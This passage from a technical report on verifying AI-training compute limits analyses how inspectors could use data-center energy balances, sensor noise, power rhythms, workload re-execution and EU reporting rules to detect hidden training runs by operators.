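The allowance keeps the total near zero at an honest site. Suppose the residual varies randomly from week to week with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, and the alarm uses an allowance of 2.5 megawatts and sounds when the total passes 20. An honest site would trigger a false alarm about once every 336 weeks, or six and a half years. A steady hidden load of 5 megawatts would trigger the alarm after eight weeks on average. An alarm based on each week's residual alone, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 25 weeks. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 11 weeks at 5 megawatts, so the running total would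 usually catch it before it finished.

A meter that reads 0.5 percent too high also produces a steady residual of 5 megawatts, and it would set off the alarm just as quickly. The inspector can avoid this false alarm by comparing the site with its own past. If the residual was 5 megawatts before and after a suspected run and 47 during it, subtracting the constant 5 leaves 42. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (2015) describes a similar effect in nuclear plants. Losses from a tank are much easier to detect when its contents should be still than during a transfer, largely because two readings from the same tank share systematic errors that cancel.

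In calculations for their model plant, Avenhaus and colleagues compared tests on the running total of the balances with tests that predict each balance from the earlier ones and use only the prediction error. For a loss of 50 kg of plutonium and a 5 percent overall chance of a false alarm, the results depended heavily on when the loss occurred.

| Pattern of the 50 kg loss | Chance of detection, running total | Chance of detection, cumulative sum of unexpected changes |
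|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in all 60 periods | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| Equal amounts in 40 consecutive periods | 6 to 12 percent | 96 percent or more |

A loss that continues through the whole record looks exactly like a constant measurement error, so neither test does much better than its false-alarm rate. If the loss starts or stops during the record, the change makes it detectable. For a loss of 500 kg spread over all 60 periods, the running total had a 94 percent chance of detection, compared with 26 percent for the test for changes.

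These results are encouraging for checking data centers, because a training run normally has a beginning and an end. The comparison also removes any constant error in predicting the declared work, which is the largest item in the error budget. The operator's best response is to keep the hidden load constant throughout the period the inspector will examine. It could also start the run on the day it opens a new hall or switches to a new declared model, to give the increase an apparently innocent cause. An inspector should therefore want records from well before the period in question, and a declaration detailed enough to show when the declared work changed.

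### Smaller areas and similar halls

The next table compares ways of looking for a hidden 90-day run at a 1-gigawatt site with twenty 50-megawatt halls. All the measurement errors are assumed values, and the run again adds to the declared load.

| Comparison | Assumed error | Smallest detectable run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site against its declared work | 10 percent, shared | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Whole site against its declared work, with better predictions | 1 percent, plus 0.5 percent for the meter | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
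| Whole site during the run against the rest of the year | 2 percent, varying from week to week | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| One hall against its declared work | 10 percent, shared | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| One hall against the other 19 | 1 percent between halls | 4 × 10²⁴ |

Measuring one of the site's 20 halls instead of the whole site makes it possible to detect a run one-twentieth the size without better predictions, because the same 10 percent error applies to a twentieth of the energy. This works only if the run is in that hall. If the operator spread a 10²⁶ FLOP run evenly over all 20 halls, each would use an extra 4.6 gigawatt-hours, which is less than half a standard deviation of the error for one hall.

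Comparing similar halls removes the errors they share. If all 20 have the same chips and the same declared work, a prediction that is 10 percent too low will be too low for all of them, and a hall that uses 5 percent more power than the others will stand out. A hall can also stand out for legitimate reasons, such as older chips or less efficient cooling. The comparison fails if the hidden work is spread equally across the halls, so it is best to combine it with a comparison over time.

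Even the figure in the table's last row is four times the strictest threshold in the treaty proposals, 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. Rack-level meters could detect a run at that threshold in some cases. A rack of 32 H100s would complete about 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need ten such racks. If the operator had declared those racks idle, each would draw about three times the expected power, and a prediction error of 10 percent could not hide the difference. If the operator had declared them busy, the gap would be much smaller, or absent if the declared work was invented.

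American nuclear regulations already require small balance areas. A rule reproduced by FindLaw requires certain licensees to monitor each separate step in the plant (a "unit process"). For the most sensitive material, this monitoring must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting, within three working days, a sudden loss of five "formula kilograms" (5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium).

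*Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors* (Avenhaus and Spannagel, 1997) explains that one overall balance generally gives the best chance of detecting a loss spread out in the way that is hardest to detect. Dividing the balance by time or area shows sooner that something is missing, or shows where, but usually lowers that chance. In a two-period example by Avenhaus and colleagues, an overall balance had a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss split equally between the periods, compared with 88 percent for separate tests. When the whole loss fell in the second period, the separate tests had about a 99.9 percent chance of detecting it. An inspector should therefore keep the site-wide annual balance as well as the smaller ones.

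### False alarms across many balances

A site with twenty halls that calculates a balance for each hall every month runs 240 tests a year. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per test, an honest site would have about 12 false alarms a year, and 100 such sites would have 1,200. Inspectors could not investigate that many, and operators would soon routinely dismiss real alarms as false ones.

A simple remedy is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at a site to 5 percent a year, each of the 240 tests can have a rate of only 0.02 percent. That raises the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 3.53 standard deviations, and the loss detected 95 percent of the time from 3.29 to 5.17. The smallest detectable run in a hall becomes 57 percent larger, a modest increase given that the chance of a false alarm at the site falls twentyfold. Keeping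 the rate to 5 percent for all 100 sites together would raise the detectable loss to about 6.2 standard deviations.

These calculations depend on the far tail of the bell curve, where real instruments are least predictable. A blocked flow meter or a mislabelled sub-meter can cause an error of ten standard deviations, so false alarms will be more common than calculated. The problem is worst when checking individual racks, because the 1-gigawatt site would have about 24,000 of them. A threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms could still detect work on a rack that was supposed to be idle, but it would miss small amounts of extra work on a busy one.

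Adding more kinds of test raises the combined false-alarm rate, as adding more halls does. Avenhaus and colleagues advise against using every available test at once because that rate gets out of control. They suggest using two tests, one for the running total and one for unexpected changes, and dividing the permitted false-alarm rate between them. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* proposes calculating residuals as often as every day but deciding only once a year whether to raise an alarm. Waiting for the full record causes no delay for an inspector who arrives in January to examine the previous year.

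The number of sites also depends on where an agreement sets its threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that with a lower threshold, more actors can break the agreement, which makes enforcement more expensive. A lower threshold also brings in more facilities and therefore more balances, so each balance needs a higher alarm threshold even though the runs it must detect are smaller.

### A run split among several sites

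If an operator splits a 10²⁶ FLOP run equally among ten 1-gigawatt sites, the extra 9.1 gigawatt-hours at each site is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, even if the only error is 0.5 percent in the meter. Each site then has a 7.5 percent chance of raising an alarm, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

Adding up the ten balances can reduce the error relative to the total energy, though the run's share of that energy stays the same. If the meters' errors are independent, they partly cancel, so σ for the total is 44 × √10 = 139 gigawatt-hours and the chance of detection rises to 16 percent. If all ten sites share the same error, σ is 438 gigawatt-hours and adding the balances doesn't improve detection.

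| Errors at the ten sites | Smallest detectable run, all sites together |
|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5 percent each | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Shared, 0.5 percent | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Shared, 10 percent | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |

Sites are likely to share prediction errors if they have the same chips and run the same software, and if the inspector uses one method to predict energy use at all of them. Using different methods at different sites would make the errors more independent, but the inspector would need to test each method separately against known jobs.

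Timing is a better clue, because sites that train one model together have to start and stop at about the same time, so their residuals should rise and fall together. Suppose the same 10²⁶ FLOP run lasts 90 days, and the inspector compares each site with its own record for the rest of the year. If the 2 percent week-to-week variation assumed earlier is independent between sites, the combined increase of 42 megawatts is about two standard deviations. The inspector would have a 67 percent chance of detecting it, although almost nothing would be visible at any single site. Honest sites can also become busier together, for instance when a company releases a popular model on all of them, so the inspector would have to check whether the declared work rose at the same time.

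## What if false records have been made to agree?

The tests so far all look for disagreement, whether between electricity and heat, between similar halls, or between the energy a site used and the energy its declared work should have taken. But records can agree either because they are all true or because one party wrote them all. Even true energy totals fit any account of the chips' work that would have used the same energy, which is why the invented inference left no gap in the example of the 10²⁶ FLOP run. An inspector with matching records still has to find out whether the readings are genuine and whether the operator's account of the computing is true.

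### Records with a common author

Suppose three genuine records of one month's electricity use show 100 gigawatt-hours from the meter, 98.5 from heat and 97 from water, with the same standard deviations as in the reconciliation example (0.5, 1.5 and 8). The least-squares sum is 1.0, far below the alarm level of 6.0. If the operator cuts all three records by 10 percent, the differences between them also shrink by 10 percent and the sum falls to 0.8, so the false records agree slightly better than the genuine ones.

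More logs from the same operator would not help, because the operator could lower the figures in those by 10 percent too, but a single copy held by an outside party would. If the electricity company's reading is still 100, the operator's falsified heat figure of 88.7 is about 7 standard deviations too low. The number of independent parties holding records therefore matters more than the number of records. In South Africa, where every record came from the state, inspectors had to resort to dating the ink.

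Even a genuine outside record can have more than one explanation. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, point out that readings at the grid connection can look the same whether a data center has reduced its work or switched to backup power. In July 2026, a single fault on PJM's eastern US grid caused about 3,800 megawatts of computing load to switch to backup supply. The electricity company's record would show a steep drop, although the chips could have kept working on batteries and generators. An inspector who read the drop as idle time would need the generators' fuel records to discover the mistake.

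### What an invented log has to get right

A believable monthly total is easy to invent. Minute-by-minute readings are harder, because they depend on many things outside the operator's control.

One is the delay between load and heat. Heat reaches the outdoor coolers later than electricity reaches the chips, because the cooling water has to warm up first. If the water is well mixed and the pumps run at a constant rate, then after a jump in load

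share of the extra heat reaching the coolers = 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ = volume of water ÷ flow.

The 32-megawatt facility in the earlier example needs a flow of 764 litres a second. With 1,000 cubic metres of water in the loop, the time constant τ is about 22 minutes. If the load jumps by 10 megawatts at noon, the heat record should show an extra 3.7 megawatts at 12:10, 6.0 at 12:20 and 9.5 at 13:05. A heat log faked by taking a fixed percentage of each minute's electricity use would lack this delay. An inspector can measure τ months later by watching a real change in load, provided nobody has altered the pipes or pump settings.

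Cooling records also depend on the weather. Fans and chillers use more power on hot days, and cooling towers evaporate more water per kilowatt-hour in summer than in winter. Public weather stations record temperature and humidity, so an inspector can check whether the cooling log rises and falls with them. A log copied from the previous May would show peaks that don't match this May's hot days.

A genuine log also contains gaps and odd readings that match repair invoices and orders for spare parts, because pumps fail, sensors stick at one value and technicians shut down chillers for repairs. A year-long log without any gaps or odd readings would be suspicious.

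Grid disturbances are especially useful because the electricity company records when they happen. On 10 July 2024, repeated attempts to restore a faulty line in Northern Virginia put six faults on the grid in about 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load moved to backup power for hours. A detailed log from an affected site should show a response at the right second. Inventing that response afterwards would be difficult because responses are hard to predict. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe one site that shed a fifth of its load during one voltage dip but all of it during another that was milder and slightly longer. In the 160 documents they reviewed, they found no model of a particular data center that had successfully predicted the site's response to a measured disturbance it had not been fitted to. An inspector can't calculate exactly what the response should have been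 either, but can check that it happened at the right moment.

Invented records may agree too well. Suppose the monthly difference between electricity and heat has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The inspector divides each of the year's twelve differences by 1 percent, squares the results and adds them up. An honest site's total should average about 12 and fall between 4.4 and 23.3 in 95 percent of years. A total below 1 would occur by chance about once in 70,000 years. Before accusing anyone, the inspector would have to be sure of the 1 percent, because instruments more accurate than assumed would also produce a low total.

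### Tests on fabricated sensor data

Every sensor adds small random fluctuations, or noise, to its readings, and this noise differs between devices. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020), a review of ways to protect industrial control systems, shows this for ten ultrasonic level sensors, some of the same type and model. Simple statistics of the noise, such as its variance, were enough to tell them apart. The review attributes the differences to manufacturing imperfections, which an attacker would find hard to imitate. *NoiSense* (2017) uses these differences as a fingerprint. Its software learns each sensor's noise, then checks whether later readings came from the same device. The method worked for tens of sensors, and the fingerprints stayed stable over time.

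An inspector could record the random noise in the readings of a data center's flow meter in January and compare it with the noise in the log from May. If the May readings were much smoother, or had the noise of some other device, someone might have invented them. The comparison requires the original sensor and the original readings. Averaging 900 one-second readings into a quarter-hour figure makes random noise 30 times smaller, and rounding may remove the rest. A technician may also have replaced the sensor for good reasons, which could change the noise too.

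Checking a sensor's noise won't reveal that the operator has replayed an old recording from the same sensor, because the recording has the right fingerprint. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) examines this problem at PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls. The researchers recorded signals from the reactor, played them back in place of the live ones and developed software to identify which signals were false. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes similar work at PUR-1 using invented values instead of replayed ones. Real data of this kind are rare, and most other nuclear studies test their methods on simulated signals with unrealistically clean noise.

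These experiments only partly apply to a dishonest operator. They involve an intruder who has broken into part of a plant's network, and the work on invented values assumes that the intruder knows nothing about the detection software. A data center's operator controls the whole network and could run any published test on its forged records before handing them over.

If an operator replays readings from the same archive, a computer can quickly find the repeated sequence. If the last digit of each reading is effectively random, the chance that the last digits of 20 readings in a row match those of another given set of 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. A year of one-minute readings contains about 1.4 × 10¹¹ pairs of starting points, so the chance of finding such a match in a genuine log is about one in a billion. The search will also find harmless repeats, such as those from a sensor that stuck at one value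 for an hour, but these are easy to recognise. It will find nothing if the operator replays a recording that the inspector has never seen.

### The rhythm of a training run

Even if the readings are genuine, the monthly total can't show what the chips were computing, though second-to-second changes in power might.

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and then exchange results before any can start the next step. They draw more power while computing than while waiting for the exchange, so their power use rises and falls together, roughly once a second. Chips that serve users start and finish requests at irregular times, so their power use doesn't share a steady rhythm.

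Electricity companies have seen this rhythm at a working site. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analyses readings that Dominion Energy, a Virginia electricity company, took 30 times a second at a 100-megawatt AI training load. The load's power had one component that repeated 0.4 times a second, or once every two and a half seconds, and another that repeated 0.8 times a second. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, people first mistook the slower rhythm for a grid stability problem.

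Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an inspector could find such a rhythm with a single meter for a whole facility. They had no facility recordings, so they simulated the power with a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In this model, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power drops by about 30 percent in between. In the main test, one large training run took up nine-tenths of the computing power, alongside several small ones. The comparison case replaced the large run with inference.

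The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore soon fails. Kimpson and colleagues instead cut each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measured how strongly the power fluctuated at 23 frequencies in each piece. Their software then looks for the path through the pieces with the highest

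score = average of ln(strength at the chosen frequency ÷ typical strength) − penalty for changes of frequency.

Training produces one frequency that stands out in piece after piece and moves slowly, so its path scores highly. During inference, the strongest frequency jumps at random, and the penalties keep the score low. In one example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

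With its threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

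The main limit is that all the recordings are simulated. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to create their own model of inference and have not compared it with real data. The 0.4 rhythm at Dominion's site is slower than that of any large run in their main simulations, although it is within the range the detector searches. They did not test runs that used less than a fifth of the computing power. The 90-day run in the earlier example would draw only 4 percent of a 1-gigawatt site's power, so an inspector would probably need a separate meter for each hall.

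A detected rhythm can have causes other than training. Some batch inference repeats in a similar way, and a single A100's own power controls made its power draw fluctuate 0.31 to 0.45 times a second. At a site that is allowed to do some training, the rhythm does not show whether a run was larger than declared. A site may also train without the rhythm appearing at its grid meter. Southern Company, another American electricity company, limits how much large sites' power draw may fluctuate at these frequencies, so even an honest operator may have to smooth out the rhythm. A meter closer to the chips would still record it.

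### Measurements closer to the chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings a second, of 17 language models and 25 other types of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training was easiest to recognise by the brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's internal numbers. The study's main limit is that it used only one chip. An inspector would also need physical access to install such probes.

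Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, avoided probes by using nine readings that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They took these once a second in 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. One reading a second was enough because the classifier combined nine signals from each chip and did not depend on the once-a-second rhythm. The main limit is that the operator's software reads the counters, so it could report invented values or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that improving the classifier cannot solve this.

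An accuracy of 98.2 percent can also mislead when training is rare. The software wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of recordings without training and correctly flagged 98.9 percent of those with it. If 1 percent of a site's chip-hours were training, about three quarters of the flagged recordings would be false alarms. An inspector would have to look for chips that were flagged continuously for days.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is the study that comes closest to checking a declaration. Its software was trained only on recordings of declared work, in which one H200 served a small language model or sat idle, and it raised an alarm at anything different. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that interrupted declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though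 the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time.

This approach suits a detailed declaration, since the inspector needs no examples of cheating. But an alarm shows only that the work was not what the operator declared. The check also depends on genuine recordings of the declared work, which is its main limit. When Kimpson included some training in those recordings, the software stopped detecting hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and regularly test the software with known training. Recordings from one day were also not enough, because a short recording of inference led the software to flag 29 percent of genuine inference from other days.

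Deliberate disguise reduced detection to 43 percent in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, it hid 13 percent of runs for a full day but required 93 percent more computation. It also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

### What an archive keeps

For past conduct, the rhythm helps only if someone stored fast readings at the time. Many archives keep only averages over a minute or a quarter of an hour. When a meter averages over a period T, the fraction of a regular fluctuation at frequency f that survives is

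|sin(πfT) ÷ (πfT)|,

which is never more than 1 ÷ (πfT). The table applies this to a rhythm of about once a second and to the slower one at Dominion's site.

| Averaging period | Fluctuation left, about once a second | Fluctuation left, 0.4 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.5 seconds | 64 percent | 94 percent |
| 1 second | About 0 | 76 percent |
| 1 minute | At most 0.5 percent | At most 1.3 percent |
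| 15 minutes | At most 0.04 percent | At most 0.09 percent |

A hidden run that draws 42 megawatts and drops by 30 percent between steps makes the site's power fluctuate by about 13 megawatts. If the steps come once a second, at most about 5 kilowatts of that fluctuation would remain in quarter-hour averages. At a site that draws 1 gigawatt, no software can recover the rhythm of the steps from so small a signal.

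Readings taken every second can still be useful. They preserve a rhythm as slow as the one at Dominion's site, and they can show whether several sites are working together. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, used the one-second readings that grid companies routinely collect. They removed the slow trend at each site and calculated how much of the remaining variation the sites shared. For N sites with equal variation and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

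synchronisation index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N.

The method looks for changes lasting 10 to 30 seconds that several sites share. Three unrelated sites score 0.33, and three with a correlation of 0.7 score 0.8. In a simulation with three data centers, the method clearly separated these shared changes from normal operation. Minute averages would blur most of these changes, and quarter-hour averages would remove them. The method could help detect a run split among several sites, which is almost invisible in each site's own energy balance.

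Some fast archives already exist. Dominion, the electricity company, holds one that covers more than a year, so it is not in the data center's hands. Mishra and colleagues used such readings to find when the pattern of fluctuations changed. In one three-hour stretch, their software marked the start and end of all five bursts of a fast fluctuation and raised no false alarms in the quiet periods between them. Over two months, they saw patterns last for days or weeks and then change, including one day in July when the 0.4 and 0.8 rhythms disappeared.

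An inspector could compare the dates of such changes with the declared job schedule. If the operator says that one inference service ran unchanged all summer, a rhythm that appears in May and vanishes in July needs an explanation. The method works on old recordings, and the inspector doesn't need to know in advance what training looks like at that site. But the pattern can change for innocent reasons, such as when the operator repairs its backup power equipment.

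Fast readings need little storage, so saving space is not a good reason to discard them. A meter that records two readings a second produces 63 million a year, or about 250 megabytes at four bytes each. Even 30 readings a second would need less than 4 gigabytes a year.

### Rerunning the declared work

Power readings can show that a declared history is doubtful, but confirming what the chips computed requires evidence from the computation. An inspector can get this evidence through re-execution, which means rerunning part of the declared work. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The inspector picks one at random, runs the declared program on the declared data until the next checkpoint, and compares the result with the operator's saved copy. For inference, the inspector reruns a random sample of users' requests and compares the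 answers with the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues note that the same method works for many non-AI programs, such as physics simulations that save their state as they run.

The results may not match exactly, because different types of chip round numbers differently and even the same chip can give slightly different results each time. The inspector therefore needs similar hardware and must allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues expect that operators can remove this variation for inference with little overhead. For training, they cite experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the differences that cheating caused.

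The operator must hand over the complete log before it learns which jobs the inspector will choose. If rerunning a job always reveals whether its log entry is false, a sample of 300 jobs would probably catch an operator whose log is 1 percent false, as estimated earlier. The inspector needs about 600 jobs for the same chance if reruns expose only half of the false entries in the sample.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a falsehood confined to one place. Suppose an operator joins parts of two genuine training runs and presents them as one. Every stretch between checkpoints reproduces correctly except the one where the two runs meet. If there are 1,000 stretches and the inspector reruns 30, the chance of picking the false one is 3 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running low-compute tests on every stretch. One test checks for a sudden jump in the model's internal numbers.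 Another checks whether the model retains traces of the data it has supposedly just processed, as a model normally does.

A successful rerun proves that the declared program produces the declared results, but not when or how often the operator ran it. An operator could list one job many times to fill up its chip-hours, so the inspector also has to search for near-duplicates. The operator could also create convincing answers by running the declared inference months late, but that would take a lot of chip time, which it would have to account for in the later months. To prevent backdating, the inspector can issue a random number that the operator must use in its calculations, so that the results cannot be older than the number. This doesn't work for calculations dated before the inspector's first visit, so an inspector who first arrives in January cannot use it for the previous May.

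Re-execution tests whether the declared work is a true account of what the site did, but it does not find jobs missing from the log. The physical records limit how much work the site could have done. To check for missing jobs, the inspector has to see whether the verified jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours, or whether their energy accounts for nearly all the electricity. If the inspector knows the clock setting, measuring the energy of the rerun jobs also lowers β, the bound on hidden compute that Kimpson and colleagues calculated.

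The inspector needs the operator's code and data for all this, which Scher and Thiergart consider a major drawback. They suggest rerunning jobs in a data center that both sides trust and that ideally reports only whether the results match. Even so, they warn that a government may come to consider its code and data as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. The operator must also have kept the records needed to rerun the jobs. If it deleted users' requests to protect their privacy, or old checkpoints to save space, the inspector cannot rerun the jobs that used them, whether or not the declaration was true.

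## What would inspectors need to install, and what should they do about a discrepancy?

An inspector who arrives in January to check what a data center did the previous May can use only records made at the time. Most of the work therefore has to happen in advance, when technicians install the instruments and the operator agrees which records to keep.

### Instruments for a large site

The table sets out what a 1-gigawatt site with twenty 50-megawatt halls would need.

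| Item | What it adds | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on every grid feed, with the electricity company's copy | Total energy from the grid | Usually there already, for billing |
| Meter on every generator, with fuel records | Energy that never passes the grid meter | One meter per generator |
| Two-way meter on the batteries, with a record of their charge | Reliable hourly and daily balances | One meter per battery bank |
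| Meter on each hall's supply | Detection of runs a twentieth the size, if they are all in one hall | At least 20 meters |
| Flow meter and matched temperature sensors on each cooling loop | A separate check on each hall's electricity | At least 20 sets, with regular calibration |
| Meters on the cooling towers' supply and drains | A rough third check | Useful only at sites that evaporate water |
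| Recorder taking at least two readings a second | The rhythm of a training run | About 250 megabytes per meter per year |
| Meter on each rack | Detection of runs near 10²⁴ FLOP on supposedly idle racks | About 24,000 meters |

Storing the readings would cost little. Baker and colleagues quote $90 for a two-terabyte drive, and three would hold a year of readings from all 24,000 rack meters. The meters, the labour of fitting them and any interruption to the servers would cost far more. Ordinary suppliers sell meters for power feeds and cooling loops, but Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proof server enclosures and sensors for monitoring the chips still need to be developed or identified.

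The inspector should compare electricity and heat hall by hall. This excludes outdoor transformers and offices, so nobody has to estimate the heat they lose. Each hall also needs a baseline measured while the inspector is present, because a hidden load could cause a steady gap between the two readings.

A load bank, a large electric heater that engineers use to test new halls, can check the electricity and heat instruments at once. Suppose the inspector switches on a 5-megawatt load bank while the computers' load is steady. If the electricity reading rises by 5.0 megawatts and the heat reading eventually rises by 4.8, the heat record captures 96 percent of the added energy. The test also measures how long the heat takes to reach the coolers, a delay that anyone faking a log would have to reproduce.

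Re-execution also requires either a trustworthy record of the chips' clock speed or a rule that fixes that speed. Either one might be more useful than a better power meter.

### Looking for unmetered connections

Inspectors also have to search the site for halls with their own power and cooling. They would start with the wiring and piping diagrams and follow each cable and pipe to its end. Pipes are easier to find than cables. A concealed hall drawing 42 megawatts could get its power through one or two buried high-voltage circuits, but cooling it with water that warms by 10 °C would take about 1,000 litres a second. That requires a supply pipe and a return pipe, each roughly 70 centimetres wide.

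A secret diesel generator would produce about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre of fuel, so supplying the 91 gigawatt-hours for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 23 million litres. Over 90 days, that is eight large tanker deliveries a day, which cameras at the gate would record. A gas pipeline would be harder to notice, though the gas company should have its own meter on it. Inspectors should repeat the search without notice, because the operator could connect a new cable after they leave.

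### Clocks, calibration and seals

To compare the rhythm of two halls, an inspector needs their clocks to agree within about a tenth of a second, which is possible with a satellite receiver on the roof. The inspector can check the dates in a log using the frequency of the electricity grid, if the site's meter records it. The frequency varies slightly around 50 or 60 hertz, in nearly the same way across the whole grid, and grid companies keep records of it to compare with the meter's. This would expose a log copied from another month, but not one in which the operator had altered only the power readings.

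Technicians who calibrate a meter should record its error both before and after they adjust it. Suppose a flow meter read 0.2 percent low after its calibration in April and 1.4 percent low when it was next tested in October. If it drifted steadily, its error in May was close to 0.2 percent, and the inspector can correct the May heat record. The inspector can't make that correction if the technicians noted only that the meter was accurate when they finished.

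Seals have to protect everything between the sensor and the recorder. A current transformer, which scales down the current for a large meter, has terminals outside the meter's case, where someone could divert part of its output and lower the reading without opening the meter. Baker and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident packaging, which reveals interference, from tamper-proof packaging, which prevents it and is much harder to build. A simple seal shows that someone broke it but not when, so cameras or seals that record the time are worth adding.

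### What to keep, and for how long

A seal does not stop an operator from editing a file after the recorder has written it, but a hash can reveal the edit. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different hash. If a recorder sent the inspector a 32-byte hash every hour, a year of hashes would take up 280 kilobytes and reveal none of the readings. In January, the inspector could open the previous May's files and check that they still match the hashes sent that month. The operator could have fed the recorder false readings in May, but it would have had to invent them before it knew what the inspector would ask.

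The operator should keep fast power readings for several years, so that inspectors can compare a suspicious month with the months before and after it. Users' requests are harder to keep because they may contain medical or secret information. Baker and colleagues suggest storing them for perhaps only a few days when nobody has found a discrepancy, but an inspector who arrived after that would be unable to rerun them.

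Baker and colleagues also suggest a method that suits a later inspection better. The operator sends the inspector hashes of all the requests, the inspector picks a few at random without seeing their contents, and the operator stores those and may delete the rest. Sampling a few hundred requests a month would probably expose a log that was 1 percent false. They warn that an operator who learns the selection while the service is running could adjust its later work, so the inspector should choose only after receiving a full day's hashes.

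### What European data centers already report

Operators in the European Union already send some of these figures to a government database. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year.

| Quantity | What operators report once a year | What an energy balance needs |
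|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Total energy, and energy reaching the computing equipment | Frequent readings for each feed and hall |
| Generators | Energy supplied | Frequent readings and fuel records |
| Batteries | Average capacity offered to the grid | Charge at the start and end of each period |
| Heat | Heat supplied to outside users, and average temperature of the warmed coolant | Flow, and temperatures on both sides of every heat exchanger |
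| Water | Total water and drinking water taken in | Water added to the towers and water drained from them |
| Computation | Rated performance of the servers | Records of the jobs they ran |

The rules on where to measure electricity are close to what an inspector would want. Operators have to measure it at the main supply, the secondary supply and every additional source, and keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years. The largest gap in the physical measurements is heat, because operators report a temperature but no flow rate.

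The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) is based on usable first-year returns from 770 sites, about 35 percent of the estimated total. Six of the 27 member states had no usable returns. Some operators that rent out space had no access to data about their tenants' equipment. An inspector would have the same difficulty if the company that controls the building does not control the chips.

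About 3 percent of the entries for total energy were missing or invalid, compared with 9 percent for water, 22 percent for generators and 27 percent for coolant temperature. The consultants judged 76.8 percent of the sites reliable overall. They also calculated how many hours each site would have had to run at full power to use the energy it reported, and considered nearly a third of the results potentially unreliable. Some exceeded the 8,760 hours in a year.

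Many of these errors look like honest mistakes. The median figures imply that a typical site ran for about 4,200 full-power hours, but the averages imply only 900, probably because a few operators entered their installed power in the wrong units. Some strange figures were correct. At a newly opened site, for example, the cooling plant may have been running and the batteries charging before the operator had installed many computers.

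The consultants designed their checks to find gross errors, and checks of that kind could not reveal a hidden training run. One check required only that a site's annual energy use in kilowatt-hours be at least as large as its installed power in kilowatts, so a site would pass if it reported just enough energy to run at full power for one hour.

The Commission has since revised the scheme. Under a March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), operators would state whether a certified third party validates their reporting. The generator figure would also cover all on-site generation from non-renewable sources. Both changes would help an inspector. But operators would also subtract the electricity used by heat pumps that raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse, so the reported total would no longer equal the energy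 that entered the site.

The same draft dropped the annual figures for data traffic, but these would hardly have helped expose invented inference. Operators reported traffic in exabytes, and at four bytes per token, the 125 trillion tokens in the earlier example come to only 0.0005 exabytes.

According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, a revised draft followed on 2 July. The Commission published the regulation on 21 September. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to examine it, and that the first public efficiency labels should appear in 2027.

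### Why annual totals are too coarse

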